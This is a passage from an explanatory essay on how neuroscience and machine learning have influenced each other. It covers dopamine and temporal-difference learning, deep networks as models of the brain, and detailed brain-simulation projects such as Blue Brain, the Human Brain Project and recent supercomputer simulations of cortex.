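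Byrnes's biological example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls a lobster's stomach. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. But its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes generalises that if a circuit does something useful, the useful part of the relation between its input and output can't be hopelessly tangled, even though the mechanism may be. People can therefore find out what the circuit does and why it helps, then write ordinary code that does the same.

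This leads him to the odd conclusion that the principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than those of a 100-neuron worm. A full explanation of the worm has to account for every quirk that may help it survive once in five generations, while someone building an AI has a known target, such as holding a conversation or inventing a machine, and can ignore the rest.

The lobster example is convenient, however, because everyone already knows what a rhythm is. We have no comparably clear description of what the cortex does, and a programmer would need one to reproduce it. "Learns a predictive model" describes a language model equally well, and it doesn't explain how to learn as efficiently as a child.

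Innate wiring is a more serious problem. In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. On his account, animals are born with highly structured connections that let them learn quickly. If so, a machine with the brain's learning rule but without that structure might need enormous amounts of data, as current AI does.

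Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run, so a newborn's instincts needn't involve the cortex. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex doesn't control an infant's eye, head or limb movements at birth. But the evidence from infants is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

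He also argues that the genome is too small to specify each connection in the cerebellum individually. The human cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. The genome holds less than a gigabyte (8 billion bits), or less than a sixth of a bit per granule cell. If the cells' connections are random, later cells have to learn how to use them. But genes can encode a rule that applies to billions of cells at once, so the calculation doesn't rule out innate structure.

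Learning from scratch doesn't imply that the algorithm is simple. Byrnes says his hypothesis would still hold if 50,000 parts of the cortex had 50,000 different learning algorithms. His separate argument for simplicity is that people invented quantum mechanics, which resembled nothing in our ancestors' lives, so the algorithm must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. This is a good argument against a cortex full of special-purpose tricks. It is less useful for predicting how long finding the algorithm will take, since a general algorithm can be short and still hard to find, and Byrnes allows for anything from five years to a hundred.

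Byrnes suggests that engineers can copy the wiring plan from the neuroscience literature, and that much of it may be unnecessary because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. Makin and Krakauer interpret this kind of evidence very differently. Most children who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities, and those who keep normal language often use areas of the right hemisphere that handle some language in everyone. This suggests that the cortex can't simply reassign its areas, so the wiring plan probably matters more than Byrnes thinks.

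Byrnes's argument is weakest for the steering subsystem, as he partly concedes. He can imagine an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in 499, with no tidy explanation of what it computes. He thinks an AI could do without most such instincts, including the social ones. But Marblestone thinks AI has most to learn from the brain's training signals, and suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of them. If children learn quickly because those signals direct their attention to the right things at the right ages, a builder who wants the same efficiency will have to reverse-engineer the part of the brain that Byrnes expects to be hardest to understand.

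## What neuroscience and machine learning have given each other

Finding out how a brain's training signals work would take a great deal of neuroscience, so it matters how often neuroscience has helped AI before. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues say that all the major leaps in AI began with neuroscience. But when an AI method resembles something in the brain, it was borrowed from neuroscience only if the biological finding came first and the engineers used it.

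### The record of borrowings

| Method in AI | Finding about brains or behaviour | Engineering version | Did the finding shape it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial neuron | All-or-none firing, early 20th century | Logic unit, 1943; perceptron, 1958 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | Cells in cat visual cortex, 1959 | Neocognitron, 1980; trained version, 1989 | Partly |
| Temporal-difference learning | Animal conditioning, from about 1900; dopamine match, 1997 | 1988 | Behaviour did, dopamine didn't |
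| Experience replay | Replay in sleeping rats, 1994 | 1992; Atari player, 2015 | Not at first |
| Attention | Recordings from monkeys, 1985 | 2014; transformer, 2017 | Little sign of it |
| Distributional learning | Dopamine cells in mice, 2020 | 2017 | No |

The artificial neuron is the clearest case, though McCulloch and Pitts, who founded AI by accident as Quanta Magazine tells it, gave their unit no way to learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added one in the perceptron, which compares its output y, either 1 or 0, with the right answer t and changes each weight by

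Δw = η (t − y) x

If a perceptron fires when it should have stayed silent, the learning rule lowers the weights on its active inputs. If it stays silent when it should have fired, the rule raises them. The threshold and adjustable connections came from biology, but the rule did not, since it needs a teacher who knows the right answer. A single perceptron can't learn simple functions such as "one or the other but not both". Learning these took several layers and a method for training them, backpropagation, which came from calculus.

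There is also a good case that neuroscience contributed to convolutional networks. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1959 that simple cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in a particular pattern at a particular place. They later described complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternates layers modeled on the two cell types. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

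Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist who went back to the 1959 paper, points out how much of it the engineers ignored. In a convolutional layer, every unit is a shifted copy of its neighbours. The cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded varied much more. The patches of the visual field they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, many had lopsided surrounds, and most cells responded to only one eye. Copying contradicted the data that inspired the design, but it made the networks practical by reducing the number of weights. A layer that looks at every 5-by-5 patch of a 100-by-100 picture has 9,216 units, which need 230,400 weights if each unit has its own and only 25 if they all share.

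The influence is harder to trace for experience replay. A program that learns only from its latest experience trains on long runs of similar situations and tends to forget earlier ones. With replay, it stores each situation, action and reward, and trains on random samples from the store. Long-Ji Lin introduced this in 1992 to get more use out of scarce experience. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while it explored tended to fire together again as it slept. James McClelland and colleagues then proposed that the hippocampus learns episodes quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so doesn't overwrite what it has already learned. DeepMind discussed this biology when it used replay in its 2015 program for playing Atari games, and the biology may have encouraged it to revive Lin's method.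 On the game Breakout, the program scored 317 with replay and 10 without it.

Attention matters most today, and here the claim for neuroscience is weakest. Zador and colleagues trace it to the principle that the cortex has to allocate limited resources to relevant inputs, and cite a 1985 experiment by Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone. When two objects lay in the patch of the visual field that a monkey's cell responded to, the cell responded mainly to the one the monkey was attending to. In a transformer, each token has a query q, a key k and a value v, which are all lists of numbers. The output for a token is

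a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with aⱼ proportional to e^(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists and the a's add up to 1. Tokens whose keys match the query count for more, so this is selection of a sort. But a monkey's cortex saves effort by ignoring things, whereas a standard transformer compares the query with every available token before it can ignore any of them.

The inventors don't seem to have been inspired by the cortex either. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced this kind of mechanism in 2014 because translation programs compressed each sentence into a single fixed-length list and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau later said the idea came from translation exercises at school, which involve looking back and forth between the two texts. In 2017 a team at Google dropped the recurrent loops that such programs had relied on, largely so that training could run in parallel. Zador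 told Paul Middlebrooks, in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), that transformers are "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI" and owe their success to how well they suit graphics processors. Zador is also the first author of the 2026 paper, but his 2024 judgement fits the history better than the paper does.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best match anyone has found between an algorithm and a brain involves temporal-difference learning. The part of its rule that matters here is

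δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is called the reward prediction error. Suppose that a tone always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, and that γ is 1. Before any learning every prediction is 0, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, the tone raises the prediction to 1. Nothing predicts the tone itself, so δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the tone and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the moment it was due.

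Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine cells in monkeys fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, the cells fired at the cue that predicted the juice and no longer responded to the juice itself. When the juice failed to arrive, their firing dipped at about the time it was due. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described how these recordings matched the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm Richard Sutton had published in 1988. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence. They activated rats' dopamine cells during a reward the rats already expected, when there would normally be no prediction error, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

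The algorithm came before the brain evidence, though studies of animal behaviour had helped to inspire it. Gershman thinks even that inspiration was fairly weak. Sutton and Andrew Barto published one model of animal conditioning in 1981 and a better one, based on temporal differences, in 1990. They had largely the same data both times, but by 1990 they had worked out the structure of the engineering problem.

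Distributional learning followed the same order of events. By 2017 DeepMind researchers had improved their Atari-playing programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards rather than only the average. One way to do this is to keep many predictors and give each its own learning rates, α⁺ for when the reward is higher than predicted and α⁻ for when it is lower. Suppose a reward is 10 or 0 with equal probability. A predictor with equal rates settles around 5. One whose α⁺ is four times its α⁻ settles around 8, where the upward pull (4 × 2) balances the downward pull (1 × 8), and one with the opposite ratio settles around 2. A reward of 5 then produces a negative error in the predictor at 8 and a positive error in the one at 2.

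Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, present the search for such optimists and pessimists in the brain as an example of a fruitful exchange between the two fields. They and their colleagues found both among the dopamine cells of mice. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the cells differed in the size of reward at which their response switched from negative to positive, and in how heavily they weighted good and bad surprises. These two differences were correlated, and the researchers could reconstruct the range of rewards from the cells' activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, so the scheme may not be limited to dopamine.

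Later evidence has challenged the standard account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. One group waited a minute between trials and the other waited ten. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both needed about an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The mice in the one-minute group had apparently learned nothing from nine out of ten pairings of tone and sugar water. The researchers saw similar scaling when they used shocks instead of sugar water.

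Temporal-difference learning gives no reason to expect this, because the modeller picks its learning rate, α. Making α proportional to the time between rewards would describe the result without explaining it. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective model, in which a reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) propose that learning depends on how much information a cue gives the animal about when the reward will come.

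Qian and colleagues dispute the retrospective model. They gave animals extra rewards, some announced by a second cue, and found that the unannounced ones did more to weaken an association the animals had already learned, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* counters that animals may come to treat the two cues as equivalent, in which case the announced rewards would keep supporting the original association. The dispute is unresolved. Prediction errors still describe much of what dopamine cells do in the laboratory, but it now looks less likely that the brain runs the textbook algorithm. Temporal-difference learning remains useful to engineers either way, since it worked in machines before anyone connected it with dopamine.

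### Deep networks as models of the brain

Neuroscience has probably gained more from machine learning than it has given. When The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, surveyed researchers about the most transformative recent tools, AI and deep learning featured prominently in the answers. Neuroscientists use deep networks to process data and to model the brain.

To test a network as a model of visual cortex, researchers show the same pictures to the network and to an animal. For some of the pictures, they find the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces each cell's firing, then use the same weights to predict the cell's firing for the rest. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues used this test on a network trained only to recognise objects. It explained about half of the predictable variation in the firing of cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage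 of a monkey's visual system. No earlier model had come close, and nobody had designed the network's upper layers to resemble that area.

Language models seemed to do even better. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 of them in 2021, and the best predicted close to 100% of the predictable variation in one set of brain scans of people reading sentences. It did far worse on scans of people listening to stories. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues then found a flaw in the usual test. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other, so dividing them at random puts similar scans in both the training set and the test set. A model based only on which sentences had been close together in time outperformed the language models. With a stricter division, simple features such as a sentence's length and position accounted for much of what the language models could still predict.

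Models score lower on harder tests. In the 2025 Algonauts contest, entrants predicted brain scans of four people watching films. Meta's winning entry combined networks for video, sound and text, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.21 with the scans on films unlike those it had trained on. Because the scans are noisy, even a perfect model would score well below 1. In vision, Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of different sizes. As the networks and their training data grew, their object recognition kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match to neural recordings levelled off. Evidently, improving AI no longer automatically improves models of visual cortex. Other researchers get higher scores by fitting their networks directly to recordings, as with mouse visual cortex.

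Even a high score doesn't show that the network works as the brain does. A large network has so many units that some weighted sum of them may fit the brain data even if the underlying mechanisms differ. Comparing behaviour can reveal the difference. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People classified the pictures by shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard network trained on ImageNet. Much larger networks have since reached 87%, so the gap was partly due to training and scale.

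The sharpest dispute concerns grid cells, which lie near the hippocampus. As a rat moves around, each cell fires at points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 two groups, one at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks to track position from speed and direction, and some units developed lattice patterns. This suggested that any good navigator would develop grids. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested the idea in 2022 by training more than 11,000 such networks. Nearly all learned to track position, but very few developed grids. The grids depended on training the network to report its position in a particular code, which Schaeffer and colleagues thought biologically doubtful.

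Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier models, replied that their theory already specified which codes would produce grids, and that it predicted no grids for the codes most of the 11,000 networks used. Their reply is fair, and the theory does explain when grids appear. But if grids require the right code, navigation alone doesn't explain them, and neuroscientists still have to find out why the brain would use that code.

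### What neuroscientists' methods find in a microprocessor

More data might settle how brains work if the models don't. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested that idea in 2017 on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour. They could record from every transistor at once, without noise, which nobody can do with the neurons of a mammal's brain.

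Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because that game happened to need the small general operations they carried out, like a step in addition. A careless researcher might have concluded that these transistors were specific to the game. Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning, as Hubel and Wiesel had. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they didn't directly set it. Averaging the activity over whole regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked a bit like brain waves. A method for reducing the activity to a few patterns picked out the chip's clock, but none of the analyses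 showed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

The same methods might work better on a brain than on this chip. A brain has more redundancy, and its regions are more specialised than single transistors, so damage to a region can be informative. Three games are also a very small sample of behaviour. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that better instruments will eventually reveal the brain's principles. Jonas and Kording had perfect instruments, but their analyses lacked the idea of a stored program, and it isn't obvious how anyone would get that idea from recordings.

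Gershman makes a similar argument from history. Theories of efficient coding in the senses came from information theory, models of memory from statistical physics, and models of decisions from statistics. Biologists already had these ideas and recognised them in data on neurons firing, rather than deriving them from the data. On this view, progress in understanding the brain depends on the supply of theories, some of which now come from machine learning.

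Neuroscientists are divided about what to do. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found that computational neuroscience was advancing faster than other subfields, but that the need to bring theory and data together had grown and many researchers thought the field was fragmenting. Another piece in The Transmitter argues for training large models on vast amounts of neural data. Such models may make excellent predictions, but an essay in the same magazine raises the concern that they could do so without providing understanding, just as astronomers used epicycles to predict the positions of the planets for a thousand years without understanding their motion.

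### Which field leads?

Citation counts give a rough measure of how much neuroscience and machine learning have drawn on each other. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that AI researchers have come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science, and now cite mathematics and computer science most. Within neuroscience, AI has become something of a specialty of its own. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) reports that since the 1990s this work has drawn less on biomedical fields and more on technical ones, and *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) finds that AI-related papers spread less widely through the discipline than other papers do. Citations miss ideas that everyone has absorbed; for example, hardly anyone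 who uses a convolutional network cites Hubel and Wiesel.

*Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and co-founder of DeepMind, and colleagues, is the classic defence of neuroscience's value to AI. They argue that probably very few of the vast number of possible designs work, so it makes sense to study the brain, "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". Neuroscience can also validate an algorithm that engineers already have, because finding it in the brain suggests that it belongs in a general intelligence. Gershman is sceptical about neuroscience as a source of inspiration, but recommends looking for this kind of convergence.

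Both parts of the argument look weaker now. If workable designs were so rare, the transformer, which is very unlike the brain, shouldn't have got this far. And validation has come too late to guide anyone. Temporal-difference learning had produced a strong backgammon program years before 1997, and distributional learning was already beating older methods before 2020. When an interviewer for The Transmitter (2024) asked DeepMind's Kim Stachenfeld whether the company's neuroscience route had failed, she said she didn't think so, and that neuroscience had been one of several directions the company considered viable.

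Zador and others have since shifted the argument to what AI still can't do. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to handle the physical world as skilfully as a real one. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues identify three gaps that they think scaling alone is unlikely to close, and match each with principles from neuroscience.

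One gap between AI and animals is in dealing with the physical world. AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes", and no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. On this account, animals can do such things because their bodies and brains evolved together and because they learn by predicting the results of their own actions. The gap is closing, however. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, including putting dishes in the sink. The robots ran on a model that had started as a network for images and language, so this progress owes more to machine learning than to the study of animals.

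There is also reason to be careful about saying what a machine without a body can't do. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment. Zador once similarly believed that no language model could be any good without grounding in the physical world, and argued the point with people at Google and DeepMind who had already used one. Zador's test question was what would be wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. GPT-3.5 failed it, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length, and Zador told Middlebrooks that the prediction had been wrong.

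Another gap is that most AI systems stop learning when their training ends, whereas a doctor learns from every patient. Zador and colleagues propose several memory systems that learn at different speeds, along the lines of McClelland's theory, with chemical signals like dopamine controlling when and how much each one learns. They regard long context windows and searchable documents as workarounds. That seems fair, since neither changes the model's weights, but these methods have achieved a lot, and models with fixed weights now solve open problems in mathematics. Zador and colleagues go too far when they write that a model that makes things up has no internal signal that anything is wrong. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found features inside Claude that respond to whether it recognises a name and normally determine whether it tries to answer. Some of its made-up answers occur when those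 features respond wrongly.

The third gap is efficiency. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same electricity could power some 14,000 brains from birth to the age of 20. Unlike a brain, though, a trained model can serve any number of people. Spread over 100 million users, training comes to half a kilowatt-hour each, not counting the electricity used to answer their questions. The roadmap's long-term goal is a machine that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. Neuroscience can probably help more with this gap than with the other two, although NorthPole suggests that engineers may need only one or two ideas from the field.

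If scaling can't close a gap in AI's abilities, engineers may close it by inventing something new, as they did with the transformer, rather than by borrowing from neuroscience. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a similar lesson from 70 years of AI research, which is that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods based on search and learning overtook these systems. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that designers should supply only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

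Sutton's essay argues against building in "how we think we think", the knowledge that experts believe they use. Many people read it as an argument against copying the brain, although Sutton helped to invent the most brain-like algorithm in AI. A general learning rule taken from the cortex would fit the essay's advice, as long as it kept improving with more computing power. Spaun's handwritten rules fail that test, and a long list of innate drives might too. The learning rules that have reached ImageNet pass it so far, but only by matching backpropagation. To persuade engineers on the machine-learning route, a rule from neuroscience would have to outperform backpropagation as the networks grew.

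## Detailed simulation of neurons and cortex

Researchers who don't know the brain's learning rule can try to copy brain tissue so closely that the copy includes the rule. The largest simulation projects of the past twenty years depended partly on this hope. They used biophysical models, which calculate the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane.

### From a patch of membrane to a circuit

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the equation behind most biophysical models, based on currents they had measured in a squid's giant nerve fibre:

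C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current from outside. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a small leak of other ions, each equal to a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage. Sodium stops flowing at E_Na, about +50 mV, and potassium at E_K, about −77 mV. Sodium therefore drives the voltage up from its resting value of about −65 mV, and potassium drives it down.

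The constants g_Na and g_K are the conductances with every channel open, while m³h and n⁴ are the fractions of channels open at a given moment. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured each channel as having several gates. The proportion of open gates of one kind, m, follows

dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open ones close. The equations for h and n have the same form. When an input raises the voltage, m responds first. With h unchanged, a rise in m from 0.05 to 0.9 makes the sodium conductance about 5,800 times as large, because the equation uses the cube of m. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which raises m again. Within about a millisecond h falls, closing the sodium channels, while n rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops back. The equations produce the spike by themselves, without the firing rule that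 a leaky integrate-and-fire model needs.

This realism requires about 20 measured numbers for one patch of membrane, most of them constants in the formulas for α and β. A cortical neuron has many more kinds of channel than the squid fibre, and its voltage differs from place to place. Modellers therefore cut the cell into compartments, short cylinders that each have their own voltage. For compartment j of an unbranched stretch,

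C dVⱼ/dt = (ion and synaptic currents) + G(Vⱼ₋₁ − Vⱼ) + G(Vⱼ₊₁ − Vⱼ)

where G is the conductance between neighbours. A cell with 300 compartments and ten kinds of channel has 3,000 channel densities, and nobody can measure them all. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, fitted densities for whole regions of the cell instead: the cell body, the start of the output fibre, the basal dendrites and the apical dendrite. With ten kinds of channel, that leaves about 40 numbers. A search program that imitates evolution then adjusts them until the simulated cell responds to injected current as recorded cells do.

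A model can match the data well even if its channel densities are wrong. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that models the lobster's stomach rhythm. More than 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, even though their channel densities and synaptic strengths differed widely.

Synapses add far more unknowns. In the model that Isbister and colleagues used, each spike releases a fraction of the synapse's store of chemical messenger, and the store then refills gradually. If the fraction is a half, the first spike releases half of the full store and a second one right after it releases only a quarter, so the synapse weakens during a rapid burst. Even a simple version needs about five numbers per synapse: its location, strength, delay, release fraction and refilling time. The table shows how the total grows under these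 assumptions.

| What the model represents | Numbers to set |
| --- | --- |
| A patch of squid membrane | About 20 |
| One neuron, with uniform densities in each of four regions | About 40 densities, plus the cell's shape |
| One neuron, with separate densities in every compartment | About 3,000 densities, plus the cell's shape |
| A rat circuit with 37 million synapses | About 190 million for the synapses alone |
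| A human brain with 100 trillion synapses | About 500 trillion for the synapses alone |

Modellers can measure only a tiny share of the numbers in the last two rows. They fill in the rest with rules, such as drawing the strength of every synapse between two given cell types from the same distribution.

### Blue Brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the most sustained attempt to simulate neurons and cortex in detail, the Blue Brain Project. It ran at the technical university in Lausanne from 2005 to the end of 2024, with funding from the Swiss government. The project aimed to build the first biologically detailed simulation of a mouse brain, although its best-known results came from rats.

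Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, from the area that handles touch on the hind limb. They had recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons, but only 2,052 had stained well enough to classify by shape. They traced 1,009 of these in full. For a few rare types without a usable tracing, they used a cell of the same shape from a neighbouring layer. They then made varied copies of the traced cells to produce about 31,000 neurons of 207 types.

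A program generated the wiring, which was not mapped from a real piece of tissue. It found the places where one cell's output fibre came near another's dendrites, then limited the number of synapses to match measured densities and the usual number per connection. This gave about 8 million connections, made up of 37 million synapses.

Markram and colleagues checked the circuit against experiments they hadn't used to build it, and it reproduced a range of recordings from slices and living animals without further tuning. It also switched sharply between synchronised and unsynchronised firing as conditions such as the calcium level changed. These successes show that many separate measurements of rat cortex are consistent with one another, and that the rules for filling gaps in the patchy data work reasonably well. But the circuit had no task, so the checks couldn't show whether it computed anything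 useful to a rat.

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, published by Isbister and colleagues in January 2026, describes a model about 140 times larger, covering most of the rat's touch cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. One reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, praised the model's scale and its direct comparisons with experiments, but asked what anyone had learned from it conceptually. Most of the paper's figures dealt with one or a few small columns, and no simulation represented an animal doing a task. The comparisons with living animals mostly used data from the whisker area, which the model leaves out.

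The reviewer also objected that the model didn't reproduce all the experiments with a single set of parameters. One parameter sets the model's average firing rate as a fraction of the rate that electrodes record. Electrodes tend to miss quiet cells, so the true average is probably lower. In the reviewer's reading, values near 1 gave more realistic rates in some tests, but values of 0.3 and above tended to cause synchronised bursts like those in epilepsy. Isbister and colleagues replied that the parameter reflects a real uncertainty, and that responses to stimuli were realistic from 0.1 to 0.5. They also cited an estimate of about 0.3 from a later study of recording errors, but that study used the same model, so it isn't independent support.

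The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The models represent average tissue, not any particular brain, and are simpler for areas that are less well known. This is useful infrastructure, but much less than the simulated human brain that Markram once predicted.

### The Human Brain Project

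Markram was also the first director of the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme. When it launched in 2013, Swissinfo's *Neuroscientists count on technology evolution* described it as a venture to build a working computer model of the human brain by 2023. The project involved over 130 research institutions and had a budget of €1.2 billion, half of it from the European Union. In 2023 *Nature* put the eventual cost at about €600 million.

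Within a year, in July 2014, a group of neuroscientists sent an open letter of protest to the European Commission, and hundreds more added their names. The immediate cause was the leaders' decision to remove cognition research from the project's core. The signatories called the project's approach too narrow, doubted the quality of its management, and demanded an independent review before the Commission renewed the funding. Peter Dayan, who had helped connect dopamine with temporal-difference learning, called the goal of a large-scale simulation "radically premature".

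The project's leaders answered that they were building technology for neuroscience, not competing with laboratories for the next experiment. They argued that neuroscientists already had more data than anyone could combine, and that building a simulation would force them to combine it. This is a reasonable defence of building models, but a weaker one of building an enormous model first, since researchers can also discover inconsistent data by modelling a small circuit. In 2015 a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. The project then replaced its executive board, restored the work on cognition and put more emphasis on atlases and shared tools.

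Katrin Amunts, who later directed the Human Brain Project, defended the result as pioneering work between neuroscience and computing. Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion* lists over 3,000 publications and more than 160 free digital tools. A panel of scientists who assessed all ten years for the European Commission (2024) also reached a strongly positive conclusion, according to the *Independent expert report* from EBRAINS, the project's online research platform. The main outcomes the panel praised included EBRAINS itself.

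Whether the Human Brain Project succeeded depends on which goal we use. In 2012 it promised to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of computer-based brain research, and by that standard it did well, but it didn't produce a working model of the human brain. Its best-known medical simulation, which Viktor Jirsa's group developed to help plan epilepsy surgery, represents each region of the patient's brain with a few equations and doesn't model individual neurons.

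### Larger simulations since 2024

Detailed simulation has continued to grow without these two projects. In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov at the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to GeekWire, each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate. Arkhipov said that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

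The team showed that a supercomputer can run such a model efficiently, but not that the model behaves like a mouse's cortex. Its synapses don't learn, it omits chemicals such as dopamine that adjust whole regions, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov told GeekWire that being able to run a brain model doesn't make it accurate or complete. Yamazaki, in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), called it "only the first step".

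Human-scale simulations use much simpler neurons. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues used a Chinese supercomputer to simulate 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses. They divided a brain scan into about 20,000 small blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and used a scan of the brain's fibres to set the probability of connections between blocks. They assigned each synapse a random strength and delay. The table compares this simulation with three others. The cat model's speed comes from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), and the earlier human-scale model's speed comes from Schons (2025), *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

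| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat-scale cortex (2009) | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | Simplified | 643 times slower than real time at an average of one spike a second |
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | About 120 times slower |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 times slower |
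| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point | Not reported |

Feng and colleagues mainly measured how well the program used the machine. Their biological check was very small: they plotted the spikes of 5,638 of the model's 86 billion neurons, all from the touch cortex, in a normal and an epileptic version. Firing was steady in the normal version and more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one.

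CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating a synapse from a random seed each time the program needs it, instead of storing it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regeneration works only if synapses never change, because a seed can't reproduce a strength that was learned. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they think there isn't enough evidence to model it reliably across the whole brain. Adding it later would take away much of the memory saving, since the program would have to store the learned strengths.

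### How much detail matters

Modellers have to choose between simulating many simple neurons and fewer complicated ones. They can partly test this choice by simulating the same cell or circuit at two levels of detail and measuring what the simpler version gets wrong.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) fed many patterns of synaptic input to a biophysical model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's output, including the time of each spike to the millisecond. An accurate match required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

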